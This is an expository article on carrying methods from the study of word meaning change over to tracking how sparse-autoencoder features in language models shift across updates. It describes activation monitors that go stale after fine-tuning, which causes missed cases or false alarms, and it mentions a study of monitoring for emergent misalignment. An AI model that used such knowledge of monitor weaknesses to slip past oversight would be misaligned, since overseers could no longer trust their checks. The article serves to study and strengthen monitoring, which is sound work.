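# Tracking how the meaning of a model's internal features changes across updates, with methods from the study of word change

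## How meaning change is measured in words, and what would be measured in a model

Lexical semantic change detection, a branch of computational linguistics, measures how the meanings of words change over time. Researchers gather texts from different periods, represent each word in each period as a list of numbers that summarises the contexts it occurs in, and compare the word's lists across periods. A similar problem arises with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers can identify quantities inside these models, called features, that rise when the text concerns a recognisable topic, such as a landmark or a flaw in computer code. Features could be used to monitor a model, but developers keep retraining and adjusting their models, and a feature that tracked one topic before an update may track a somewhat different one afterwards. The methods developed for words are a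 natural choice for detecting such changes. No study appears to have run the whole procedure on a deployed model, so the case for it rests on findings about words, findings about the insides of models, and a good deal of inference connecting them.

### Words as lists of numbers

The word methods start from the distributional hypothesis, which linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put forward in the 1950s: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a recent borrowing from Cantonese. Someone who has never seen the word, but who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard turn up in the same surroundings. (It is water spinach.)

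A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word by its contexts. The simplest kind lists how often each of some chosen context words occurs within four words of the target word in a large body of text. With just "pie", "data" and "computer" as context words, Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia give the vectors (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information".

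To compare two vectors $v$ and $w$, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The numerator is large when both vectors have large numbers in the same places. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths. Without it, a common word would look similar to everything because it has high counts everywhere. "Information" has about twice the counts of "digital" here, but their vectors point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine is 0.996. The cosine of "information" and "cherry" is 0.018. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so the distances are 0.004 and 0.982.

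Most work on word change uses a more compact kind of vector. The word2vec programs, from 2013, give each word a vector of random numbers, then adjust the numbers until the vector is good at predicting which other words occur near that word. The vector typically has between 50 and 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. It also combines all the uses of a word. Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, consider this a weakness for words with several senses, and contrast it with newer language models, which produce a new vector for each occurrence of a word.

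### From two periods to a change score

In the early twentieth century, "broadcast" still referred to scattering seed over a field. From about 1920, it came to refer to radio transmission. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) measured such shifts on a large scale, using a procedure that became standard. They split six collections of text, covering four languages, into decades. The largest collection, English books digitised by Google, contained about 850 billion words from 1800 to 1999. For each decade they learned a separate set of word vectors, most of them 300 numbers long. Separate training runs produce vectors with arbitrary orientations, so they rotated the sets into common coordinates before comparing them.

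There are two ways to compare word vectors across decades. One is to follow a pair of words through time. The cosine between "broadcast" and "radio" should rise from decade to decade, while the cosine between "broadcast" and "seed" falls. This suits a researcher who already suspects a particular change. The other is to use the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two decades as a change score. This requires no prior suspicion, because anyone can compute the score for the whole vocabulary and sort the words by it. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018) describes the general task in similar terms, as finding the words whose meaning differs between periods, or those that changed most, given texts from periods 1 to $n$.

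Word2vec vectors learned from the large English collection moved in the right direction for every word on a list of shifts documented in dictionaries and earlier studies, and 89 per cent of the movements were statistically significant. The procedure was less reliable when used to find changed words by ranking the vocabulary. Of the ten words in English fiction with the highest change scores between the 1900s and the 1990s, Hamilton and colleagues judged seven to be genuine shifts. "Wanting", for example, had changed in meaning from "lacking" to "wishing for". But "romance" was also on the list, because the text of some books included advertisements from their covers. A high change score shows that a word's recorded contexts differ, but not necessarily that its meaning does.

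### What there is to measure inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation. *Distributional Semantics*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats language models as a generalisation of the distributional approach, with something very like word embeddings at the bottom of the stack. In higher layers, a token's activation depends on the passage around it.

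The individual numbers in these vectors, and the model's individual neurons, are poor measures of meaning because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in the space of activations, which are weighted combinations of the numbers. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that responds to a recognisable kind of input.

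The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes how active each feature $i$ is, setting negative results to zero:

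$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\; e_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ an offset, both of which the network learns. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. Each feature has a decoder direction $d_i$, the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation per unit of activity, and the decoder adds these up along with a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

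$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared gap between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activity and so pushes training to explain each activation with a handful of features. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The finished set of features is called a feature dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Changes in the remaining variance, up to 35 per cent, would not show up in any feature.

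Nearly all the text that most strongly activates feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, and other bridges and monuments activate it more weakly. The training process supplied only the number, and the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is an interpretation that someone added after looking at examples.

A feature's firing pattern is the set of inputs on which it is active, and how strongly. Its decoder direction is the vector it contributes when active. One can change while the other stays largely the same. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) traced features through the training of two small open models from the Pythia family. In each model they found about fifty long-lived features whose firing patterns were largely settled within the first 1% of training, while their decoder directions kept moving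 for most of the remaining training.

The versions to compare are checkpoints, copies of the model's weights that developers save during training. Developers often fine-tune the model afterwards, training it further on a smaller body of material to give it some skill or manner, and they can save checkpoints then too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes using one fixed dictionary to read a model's features during reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. At the last checkpoint, about 72 per cent of the features active in either the original or the updated model were active in both, and the dictionary's reconstruction error had barely changed. That is a fair amount of turnover, but a feature can start or stop being active without changing its meaning.

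### Why an out-of-date label matters

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and raises a flag when, for example, a user asks for something harmful. Suppose a developer builds one on a feature labelled "personal information" and then fine-tunes the model for customer service. The monitor still reads the same feature, but that feature may now also activate on any text laid out like a form, which would cause false alarms, or it may no longer activate on home addresses, so the monitor would miss them. In either case, the activation values would look ordinary.

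In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors on two open models, froze the monitors, updated the models in twelve ways, and scored every monitor on the same test inputs before and after. The score was AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases. It fell that much in 43 per cent of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and in 54 per cent with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The results also varied widely with what the monitor detected. Across all updates, drops of that size occurred in 57 per cent of cases for personal information monitors and 8 per cent for refusal monitors.

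Duan's monitors were linear probes, classifiers fitted directly to the activations, rather than features from a dictionary. Applying the result to feature labels is therefore an inference, though it seems reasonable because an encoder also reads activations along a direction fixed in advance. A monitor can also go stale without the concept changing. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the models still represented the distinction, only along a different direction. A measure of meaning change would have to tell a changed concept from a changed direction, which a drop in accuracy cannot do.

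### Carrying the procedure over

The parts of the word procedure have fairly direct counterparts in a model:

| Word change | Feature change |
|---|---|
| Word | Feature |
| Period | Checkpoint |
| Texts of the period | Probe set |
| Spelling | Feature index |

A probe set is a fixed collection of inputs that researchers run through every version of the model. The feature index is the feature's number in its dictionary, like 31164353 above.

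The correspondence is loosest in the third row. Historical texts are both the source of the word vectors and the evidence of what the word meant. In a model these roles are separate, since the training data cause a change and the probe set only reveals it. A feature for drug dosages could change completely during a fine-tune on medical records, and a probe set of small talk would not reveal it.

In return, the probe set lets model researchers compare the same inputs before and after an update, which historians of language can never do. Texts from two periods differ in subject, genre and quality as well as in what the words mean, and these differences affect the scores. Hamilton and colleagues had to use fiction for their search because the mix of books in the full Google collection changed over time, which pushed scientific terms to the top of the list of most changed words. Zichert and Simons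 also point to uneven digitisation, scanning errors, and the smaller amount of text from early periods.

In a model, a feature can be compared before and after an update on the same inputs, token by token. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines a feature's drift as the absolute difference between its value in the original model and its value at the same token in the current one, averaged over many tokens. The autoencoder stays frozen and acts as a fixed coordinate system. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the same arrangement on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, fine-tuned on four tasks and read through an unchanged public autoencoder. Its reasoning is that if the autoencoder has not changed, any difference in its output reflects a real change in the model. That is right about the activations, but it does not settle whether the feature's meaning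 changed, for the reason Duan's retrained probes show.

What researchers can learn from a fixed probe set also depends on how much of the data they keep. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) is about detecting the broad misbehaviour that sometimes follows narrow fine-tuning. One of its baselines runs the same 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint, averages the activations over all of them, then passes the average through a frozen autoencoder with 256 features. This yields a single number per feature per checkpoint. That may be enough for an alarm, but the averaging discards which prompts each feature fired on, so a feature that started firing on a different set of prompts could look unchanged.

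Words are easier to track than features in one respect, because their spelling can stay the same while their meaning changes. "Broadcast" is spelled the same in 1900 and 1990, so researchers know which later word to compare it with. A feature's number identifies it in this way only while the dictionary of features stays frozen. If researchers refit the dictionary to the new version of the model, the numbering starts afresh. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that an autoencoder has no preferred order for its features, so two training runs could find exactly the same ones and number them differently.

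Two dictionaries fitted to the same model usually do not find exactly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted dictionaries of about 131,000 features to the same part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random starting point. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each to one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They found that a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time on average, counting two features as the same when the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. The two figures need not conflict, since the models and dictionary sizes differ. The features that failed to reappear were mostly rare ones tied to punctuation or fragments of words, and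 removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a monitor for a rare danger might well depend on a rare feature.

The model did not change between any of these dictionaries, but features also lack shared names when it does. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares 32 dictionaries, each fitted separately to one snapshot of Pythia-160M during training, and reports that they provide no feature index shared across the snapshots. Stecher and colleagues linked features between checkpoints afterwards, by the correlation of their firing patterns. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead started each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one, so that feature numbers carried over, and then tracked what each numbered feature responded to as training went on. Some features responded to a single word throughout.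 Others shifted to a different word or broadened to a concept, which is about as close as the literature comes to a "broadcast" among features. But these features kept their numbers partly because of how the researchers set up the autoencoders, whereas "broadcast" kept its spelling without any such intervention.

Refitting can produce differences between dictionaries even when the model has not changed, and word vectors have the same problem, so a change score above zero is not by itself evidence that meaning has changed. A no-change control is a comparison built like the real one, except that no meaning can have changed, so any change measured in it is noise. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) made one by shuffling five-word snippets of twentieth-century English fiction across the decades, so that every "decade" held the same mixture. The average change scores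 were still significantly above zero.

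## Deciding what counts as a change in a feature's meaning

A change score also depends on what the researcher chose to compare. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) point out in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* that every metric of word change rests on an assumption about what semantic change is. Researchers have more to choose between with features, because an update can alter when a feature fires, which direction it writes into the activation, or what the rest of the model does with that direction. These can change separately, so each needs its own measure.

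### Measuring firing, direction and effect

To compare firing patterns, researchers record the feature's activity at every token of the probe set in both versions of the model. If $A$ is the set of tokens on which the feature was active before the update and $B$ the set afterwards, a simple measure is their overlap:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Another measure is the correlation between the feature's activity values before and after the update. Suppose the probe set has 10,000 tokens, and the feature was active on 100 of them before the update and on the same 100 plus 100 new ones afterwards. The overlap is 0.5. If all the firings are equally strong, the correlation is 0.70, but if the new ones are a tenth as strong as the old, it is above 0.99. Overlap counts faint and strong firings equally, while faint firings barely affect the correlation, so it makes sense to report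 both. If the feature fires twice as strongly everywhere, the average absolute difference used in *From Weights to Features* changes, but overlap and correlation don't.

The cosine distance between a feature's decoder directions in the two versions measures how much the direction the feature writes has changed. A frozen dictionary uses the same decoder directions for both versions, so this distance is always zero. The distance is informative only if researchers refit the dictionary to the new version, match the features, and put both versions into the same coordinates.

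A feature can score well on direction and still not work. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of autoencoders on small artificial models, points out that a decoder direction can be exactly right even when the encoder never fires in the presence of the concept.

To find out what a feature causes, researchers have to intervene on it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, remove a feature from the rebuilt activation and record how the model's logits change. (Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities.) In the notation used earlier, the effect of feature $i$ in context $c$ is

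$$\Delta_i^{(c)}=L_c\big(\hat{x}-f_i(x)\,d_i\big)-L_c(\hat{x})$$

where $L_c$ stands for the remaining layers of the model, which turn an activation into logits. Both terms start from the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. If the baseline were the original activation $x$, the difference would also include the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Hoang and colleagues' results suggest that averaging these effects into one vector per feature and comparing the averages across versions would often mislead. They studied three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each, all for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Among roughly 10,600 features involved in recalling which country a city is in and with enough data to analyse, only 25 pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Among 239 features active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only 3 did. A feature that helps with copying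 has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Such features can still matter a great deal. When the researchers removed nine of them together, accuracy on a task of matching words to labels fell from 100 to 18 per cent. Removing nine similarly active features left accuracy at 94 per cent.

It is therefore safer to compare effects prompt by prompt, taking the cosine distance between $\Delta_i^{(c)}$ before and after the update and then averaging over prompts. It also seems better to add the same fixed amount of the decoder direction in both versions than to remove the feature, because removing a feature that fires more strongly after the update will have a larger effect even if the later layers have not changed. The logits at later tokens seem worth recording too, because, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains, a feature can influence which earlier tokens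 the model attends to without matching any recognisable token in the input or output.

The tokens that activate a feature are often a poor guide to its effect on the output, even within a single version of a model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features from two Gemma models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its decoder direction points to, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those tokens. Most features did not score high on both. One feature in an early layer activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output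 score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

### One feature, three updates

Imagine a pharmacy chatbot with a feature that fires on amounts of medicine, such as "200 mg of ibuprofen". When the feature is active, the model is more likely to tell the user to check with a pharmacist. The developer has labelled the feature "drug dose" and built an alarm that uses it.

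Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on nutrition advice, and the feature starts firing on "200 g of flour" as well. The overlap falls to 0.5, but the other two measures don't change, because the feature's decoder direction is the same and it still promotes the pharmacist warning. Most people would say the feature's meaning has broadened, and the alarm will now go off for recipes.

After another update, a refitted dictionary contains a feature that fires on the same tokens and produces the same warnings, but its decoder direction is at a cosine distance of 0.4 from the old one. The later layers have adapted to read the new direction. Calling this a change of meaning would be odd. The case is realistic because, in the long-lived features that Stecher and colleagues followed, firing patterns settled well before directions did. The developer still has to update the alarm if it reads the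 old direction.

In the last case, the developer fine-tunes only the layers above the dictionary's layer. The activations at the dictionary's layer are identical before and after on any input, so the overlap and the correlation are exactly 1, and refitting the dictionary would not reveal a change. But the later layers have stopped turning the feature into a warning, and only an intervention would show this. The feature still detects drug doses, so its label correctly describes its input but is wrong about what the feature does. Word vectors offer no precedent for this case, because they record a word's contexts and not its effect on readers.

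### Changed use and changed meaning

Linguists have long had difficulty with words whose contexts change while their meaning does not. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, found many names among the words with the highest change scores on a forum for Liverpool football supporters. One of their examples is Fernando Torres, who left Liverpool for Chelsea in 2011 and later joined Atlético Madrid. Supporters wrote about him in new contexts, but "Torres" still referred to the same man. Umarova and colleagues excluded proper names to deal with this problem.

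Ordinary words can behave in the same way. Del Tredici, Fernández and Boleda (2018), in *Short-Term Meaning Shift*, compared posts on the same forum from 2011–13 and 2017, and asked 26 of its members whether 97 words had changed in meaning. The change scores correlated only moderately with the members' judgements (0.49). "Stubborn" had a high score even though its meaning had not changed, because in 2017 supporters used it almost exclusively about one coach. "Pharaoh" had gained a new meaning as the nickname of an Egyptian player, but its score stayed low. Supporters kept up the joke with references to Tutankhamun, so the surrounding words were still about Egypt.

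The equivalent of "Torres" is a feature that fires on new inputs only because the mix of inputs has changed. Suppose the drug dose feature fires on 80 per cent of questions about prescriptions and 40 per cent of questions about medicine for pets, both before and after an update. At first, 900 of every 1,000 questions concern prescriptions and 100 concern pets, so the feature fires 720 and 40 times, and pets account for about 5 per cent of firings. Then the pharmacy starts selling to vets, and the split becomes 300 and 700. The feature now fires 240 and 280 times, and pets account for 54 per cent of firings. A reviewer who looked at recent examples would conclude that the feature's meaning had changed, although it responds to each kind of question exactly as before.

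On a fixed probe set, this feature would have a change score of zero, which is correct because its meaning hasn't changed. If the probe set contains no questions about pets, a more direct test is to run the old version of the model on the new inputs that make the feature fire. If the feature also fires on them in the old version, only the mix of inputs has changed. The test requires identical text in both runs, including any earlier replies by the chatbot, because an updated model writes different replies and so changes its own input.

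Without the old version, the best clue may be how varied the new contexts are. Del Tredici and colleagues measured the average distance between a word's contexts in the later period, and expected it to be small for words like "stubborn" that had become attached to one person. This distance correlated with the members' judgements at 0.55 and was not significantly related to the change score, so it added information. But it is far from decisive. Umarova and colleagues suspect that some false alarms on the same forum came from words that occurred in varied contexts with one constant meaning.

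A change in the mix can still be a problem for the developer. Everyone who used the label "drug dose" may have assumed it referred to human patients, and it seemed accurate because questions about pets were rare. The alarm's error rate may also have changed a lot. The developer can fix this by correcting the label and retesting the alarm on current traffic, rather than looking for something the update did to the model.

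### Overall movement and new neighbours

Linguists distinguish kinds of change in a word's meaning. In *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) compare two measures. The global measure is the usual cosine distance between a word's vectors in two periods. For the local measure, they find the word's 25 nearest neighbours in each period, pool the two sets, and make a list for each period of the word's cosine similarity to every word in the pool. The score is the cosine distance between the two lists, so it is high when the word has moved closer to some neighbours and away from others.

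"Promise" went from "I promise to pay you" to "the day promised to be lovely", a gradual extension that linguists see in many verbs. Between the 1850s and the 1990s, it changed more on the global measure, while "cell", which went from prisons to phones, changed more on the local one. Four other well-known examples fit the expected pattern, and in all six collections of text the local measure gave relatively higher scores to nouns and the global measure to verbs. The large-scale evidence is indirect because it uses nouns to represent cultural change and verbs to represent regular linguistic change, but it is enough to support Hamilton and colleagues' advice to choose a measure that suits the task.

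The same pair of measures would work for decoder directions in refitted dictionaries. If an update moves the drug dose feature along with the features for tablets, side effects and prescriptions, the global score will be high and the local score low. If the feature moves away from these and towards features for cooking, the local score will be high too. The local score looks more useful for checking a label. This is an inference from research on word change, and it relies on related features having similar directions. *From Weights to Features* makes that assumption explicitly, on the grounds that features with similar directions have similar effects on later layers. In Hoang and colleagues' experiments, one direction's effect varied considerably between prompts, so a change of neighbours is better treated as a reason to look at examples than as a finding about behaviour.

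### Whether meanings can be counted

The most influential benchmark for word change, *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020), treats a word's meaning as a set of separate senses. It set two tasks, deciding whether a word gained or lost a sense between two periods and ranking words by how much the relative frequencies of their senses changed. The two measures can differ sharply. In the benchmark's samples, the Swedish word "ledning" gained a sense that went from 0 uses to 14, so it counts as changed, but its graded score is only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 because its main sense stayed dominant. The German "Eintagsfliege" (literally a mayfly, figuratively something short-lived) counts as unchanged but has a graded score of 0.66, because its two main senses went from 12 and 45 uses to 85 and 6.

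Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, object that this reduces meaning change to a change in a word's list of senses. Senses rarely have sharp boundaries, and a word can change by entering new constructions or registers without gaining a sense that a dictionary would include. The list also depends partly on the annotators, on how the designers grouped the annotators' judgements, and on the threshold for counting a sense as new. The benchmark marks the German "Seminar" as unchanged, but Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department to a course.

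They also acknowledge that the simplification makes annotation and evaluation feasible. The benchmark's designers had people judge how closely pairs of uses were related, then grouped the uses into senses from those judgements. A word with 200 uses has 19,900 possible pairs, so people judged only a sample. Even so, the work took about 100,000 judgements and 1,000 hours, and cost twice the budget.

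The objection applies at least as strongly to features, which activate by degrees. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges, and nothing about the model determines whether those bridges are part of the feature's meaning. But a developer has to decide whether a label still holds, and a reviewer can judge whether the feature now fires on a new kind of input much more easily than how far it has drifted. A reasonable compromise is to store the continuous scores, sort inputs into kinds only when someone reviews a feature, and state how many new firings count as a new kind.

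### Which measure for which purpose

An alarm can go off falsely or miss cases, and the plain overlap does not distinguish these failures. Goworek and Dubossarsky's metric for words matches each use in one period to its closest counterpart in the other, and they score each direction separately to tell broadening from narrowing. The equivalent for a feature on a fixed probe set is to compute $|A\cap B|/|A|$, the share of old firings that survive, and $|A\cap B|/|B|$, the share of current firings that also occurred before the update. In the flour example these are 1 and 0.5, which indicates broadening and therefore false alarms. A low first share would indicate narrowing and therefore missed cases.

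| Purpose | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| Keep an alarm accurate | Both directional shares, plus correlation, on a fixed probe set |
| Check a label after the traffic changes | Firing on the new inputs in the old and new versions |
| Follow a feature into a refitted dictionary | Cosine distance of decoder directions, with change in nearest neighbours |
| Steer the model or remove a behaviour | Effect of an intervention, prompt by prompt |
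| Claim that a feature still drives a behaviour | Effect of an intervention, prompt by prompt |

Interventions take more computation than measuring when features fire, because one pass over the probe set gives the firing pattern of every feature in the dictionary, while each intervention tests one feature on one prompt. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) gives a reason not to limit interventions to features that fire often. Across 20 dictionaries, how often a feature fired was only weakly related to whether it mattered causally (rank correlation 0.24), and in three of the four dictionary designs the rarer features were more likely to matter. A better rule is to intervene on every feature that the developer uses to control the model or explain its behaviour, whatever its firing score.

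## Putting two versions into the same coordinates

The cosine distance between a word's vectors from two decades, or between a feature's decoder directions in two dictionaries, is meaningful only if both vectors use the same coordinates. If two surveyors map the same town but one rotates the page by a quarter turn, both maps give correct distances between buildings, but the church is at (3, 1) on one map and (−1, 3) on the other. Someone who compared these coordinates directly would conclude that the church had moved.

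### Why separate training runs disagree

Count-based word vectors do not have this problem, because each number belongs to a named context word. The numbers in word2vec vectors have no names. Skip-gram, the version of word2vec that most of these studies use, gives each word $i$ a vector $v_i$ for its role as the target word and a second vector for its role as context. Training depends on these vectors only through the dot products $v_i\cdot w_j$, where $w_j$ is the context vector of word $j$. The larger the dot product, the more likely the model thinks it is that word $j$ occurs near word $i$. Now apply the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ to every vector. An orthogonal matrix is a rotation or reflection, so $Q^\top Q=I$, and

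$$(Qv_i)\cdot(Qw_j)=v_i^\top Q^\top Q\,w_j=v_i\cdot w_j$$

The rotated vectors predict the text exactly as well as the originals, so the text doesn't determine the orientation. The orientation a run ends up with depends largely on the random numbers used at the start of training. Rotation also doesn't change the cosines between words within a run, so inspecting one set of vectors by itself reveals no problem.

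Asztalos, Palla and Czégel (2022), in *Subdiffusive Semantic Evolution in Indo-European Languages*, point out that training could also stretch the word vectors and shrink the context vectors to compensate. They exclude such cases by requiring the cloud of word vectors to keep the same size. They also note that two runs on identical text differ by more than a rotation, because random sampling during training leaves the words in slightly different arrangements. They therefore train several times on each period, align the runs, and average them before comparing periods.

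### Finding the best rotation

Hamilton and colleagues align two periods by looking for the rotation that brings each word as close as possible to itself. Let the columns of $X$ be the word vectors from the first period and the columns of $Y$ those from the second, with the same word in the same column of each. The orthogonal alignment problem, also called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, is

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\|QX-Y\|_F^2=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\sum_i\|Qx_i-y_i\|^2$$

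The restriction to orthogonal matrices matters because they preserve lengths and angles. A general linear map would usually fit better, but it could stretch some directions and squash others, which would alter the relations between words that researchers want to compare.

The problem has an exact solution, which Peter Schönemann published in the 1960s. Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, give a derivation for activations that works equally well for words. Expanding the square gives

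$$\|QX-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top QX)$$

The first two terms do not depend on $Q$, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. This trace is the sum of the dot products between each rotated old vector and its new counterpart. Let $M=YX^\top$, and take its singular value decomposition $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_k\ge 0$. Matrices inside a trace can be moved from one end of the product to the other, so

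$$\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top QX)=\mathrm{tr}(QV\Sigma U^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,U^\top QV)=\sum_k\sigma_k R_{kk},\qquad R=U^\top QV$$

$R$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every $R_{kk}$ equals 1, which makes $R$ the identity matrix. Solving for $Q$ gives

$$Q=UV^\top$$

The calculation is fast even for large vocabularies, because $M$ has only as many rows and columns as the vectors have numbers.

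The rotation can be fitted on only part of the vocabulary, and the words used to fit it are called anchors. In *Dynamics of Meaning*, Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026) studied Sinhala from the thirteenth to the twentieth century with a collection of about 65,000 words. Only 210 words occurred in all six centuries they compared, so they fitted the rotations on those. That is enough for vectors of 50 numbers, the length they used for word2vec. With vectors of 300 numbers, 210 anchors would leave at least 90 dimensions in which every rotation fits equally well, and any score that depended on them would be arbitrary.

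### A worked example in the plane

Four unit vectors in the first version point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In the second version, all four have turned by 90 degrees because the orientation is arbitrary, and the first has turned a further 60 degrees because its meaning changed, so the new angles are 150, 180, 270 and 0 degrees. A perfect method would recover the 90-degree turn, then give the three unchanged vectors a cosine distance of 0 and the changed one a distance of $1-\cos 60^\circ=0.5$.

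The matrix of the derivation is

$$M=YX^\top\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.866&-2\\1.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are about 2.303 and 1.303, and $UV^\top$ is a rotation by about 103.9 degrees. This is also the angle $\varphi$ that maximises the total cosine, $3\cos(90^\circ-\varphi)+\cos(150^\circ-\varphi)$. The total is 3.606 at 103.9 degrees but only 3.5 at the correct angle of 90 degrees, so the method returns the wrong rotation.

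| | True distance | Distance after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Each unchanged vector | 0 | 0.03 |
| The changed vector | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The alignment has spread part of one vector's change over the other three. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contradiction in the objective, because the alignment is fitted to map every word onto itself, including the words whose movement it is supposed to reveal.

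How much this matters depends on how many vectors change and whether they change in the same way. With 99 unchanged vectors and one changed vector, the error in the angle falls to half a degree and the false distance to less than 0.0001. But if a quarter of a large vocabulary turned by the same 60 degrees, the error would be 13.9 degrees again. If those vectors turned in different directions instead, their effects on the rotation would partly cancel out. A rotation can also absorb many more changes in higher dimensions, since it has 44,850 independent angles for 300-number vectors and only one in the plane.

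Fitting the rotation only on anchors that have not changed would solve the problem. In the example, the three unchanged vectors give a rotation of exactly 90 degrees. Researchers rarely know in advance which words are stable, but they can align once, drop the words with the highest scores, and align again. This works here because the changed vector still has by far the highest score. The method would be less reliable if many words had changed together, because the first rotation could then make the wrong words look stable.

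### Alternatives to a fitted rotation

One way to avoid the problem is to start each period's training from the previous period's vectors. *Temporal Analysis of Language through Neural Language Models* (2014) did this year by year with English books up to 2009, then compared each word's vectors by cosine without any alignment. This assumes that training moves the words whose contexts have changed but does not rotate the space as a whole. A slow rotation would not affect the training objective, however, so nothing prevents it. Words that are rare in the new period cause a separate problem. A word that does not occur at all keeps its old vector and gets a change score of exactly zero, even though there is no evidence that its meaning stayed the same.

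Gonen and colleagues instead find each word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in each of the two spaces and count how many words appear in both lists. The smaller the overlap, the higher the word ranks as a candidate for change. A rotation does not affect which words are near each other, so the method needs no alignment. A reviewer can also read the lists to see how a word's use differs. In tweets by older celebrities, the neighbours of "dam" included "river" and "reservoir", while in tweets by younger ones they included "damm" and "mannnn".

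The neighbour method's rankings were also more stable. Gonen and colleagues trained the word vectors twice from different random starting points, and more of the top-ranked words stayed at the top with the neighbour method than with alignment in every division of text they tried. Names dominated many of the alignment method's top-ten lists, which the researchers think is because names are hard to map between spaces. A group of names can move together without any of them changing its neighbours.

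Neither method agreed better with human judgements on both test sets. On 21 German words that differ in meaning between general and specialised texts, the neighbour method's ranking correlated with the judgements at 0.86 and alignment's at 0.80. On 19 German words that changed meaning over time, the correlations were 0.59 for the neighbour method and 0.81 for alignment. These sets are too small to show which method is better in general. The neighbour method also misses a change in a word's meaning when the word's whole neighbourhood changes along with it.

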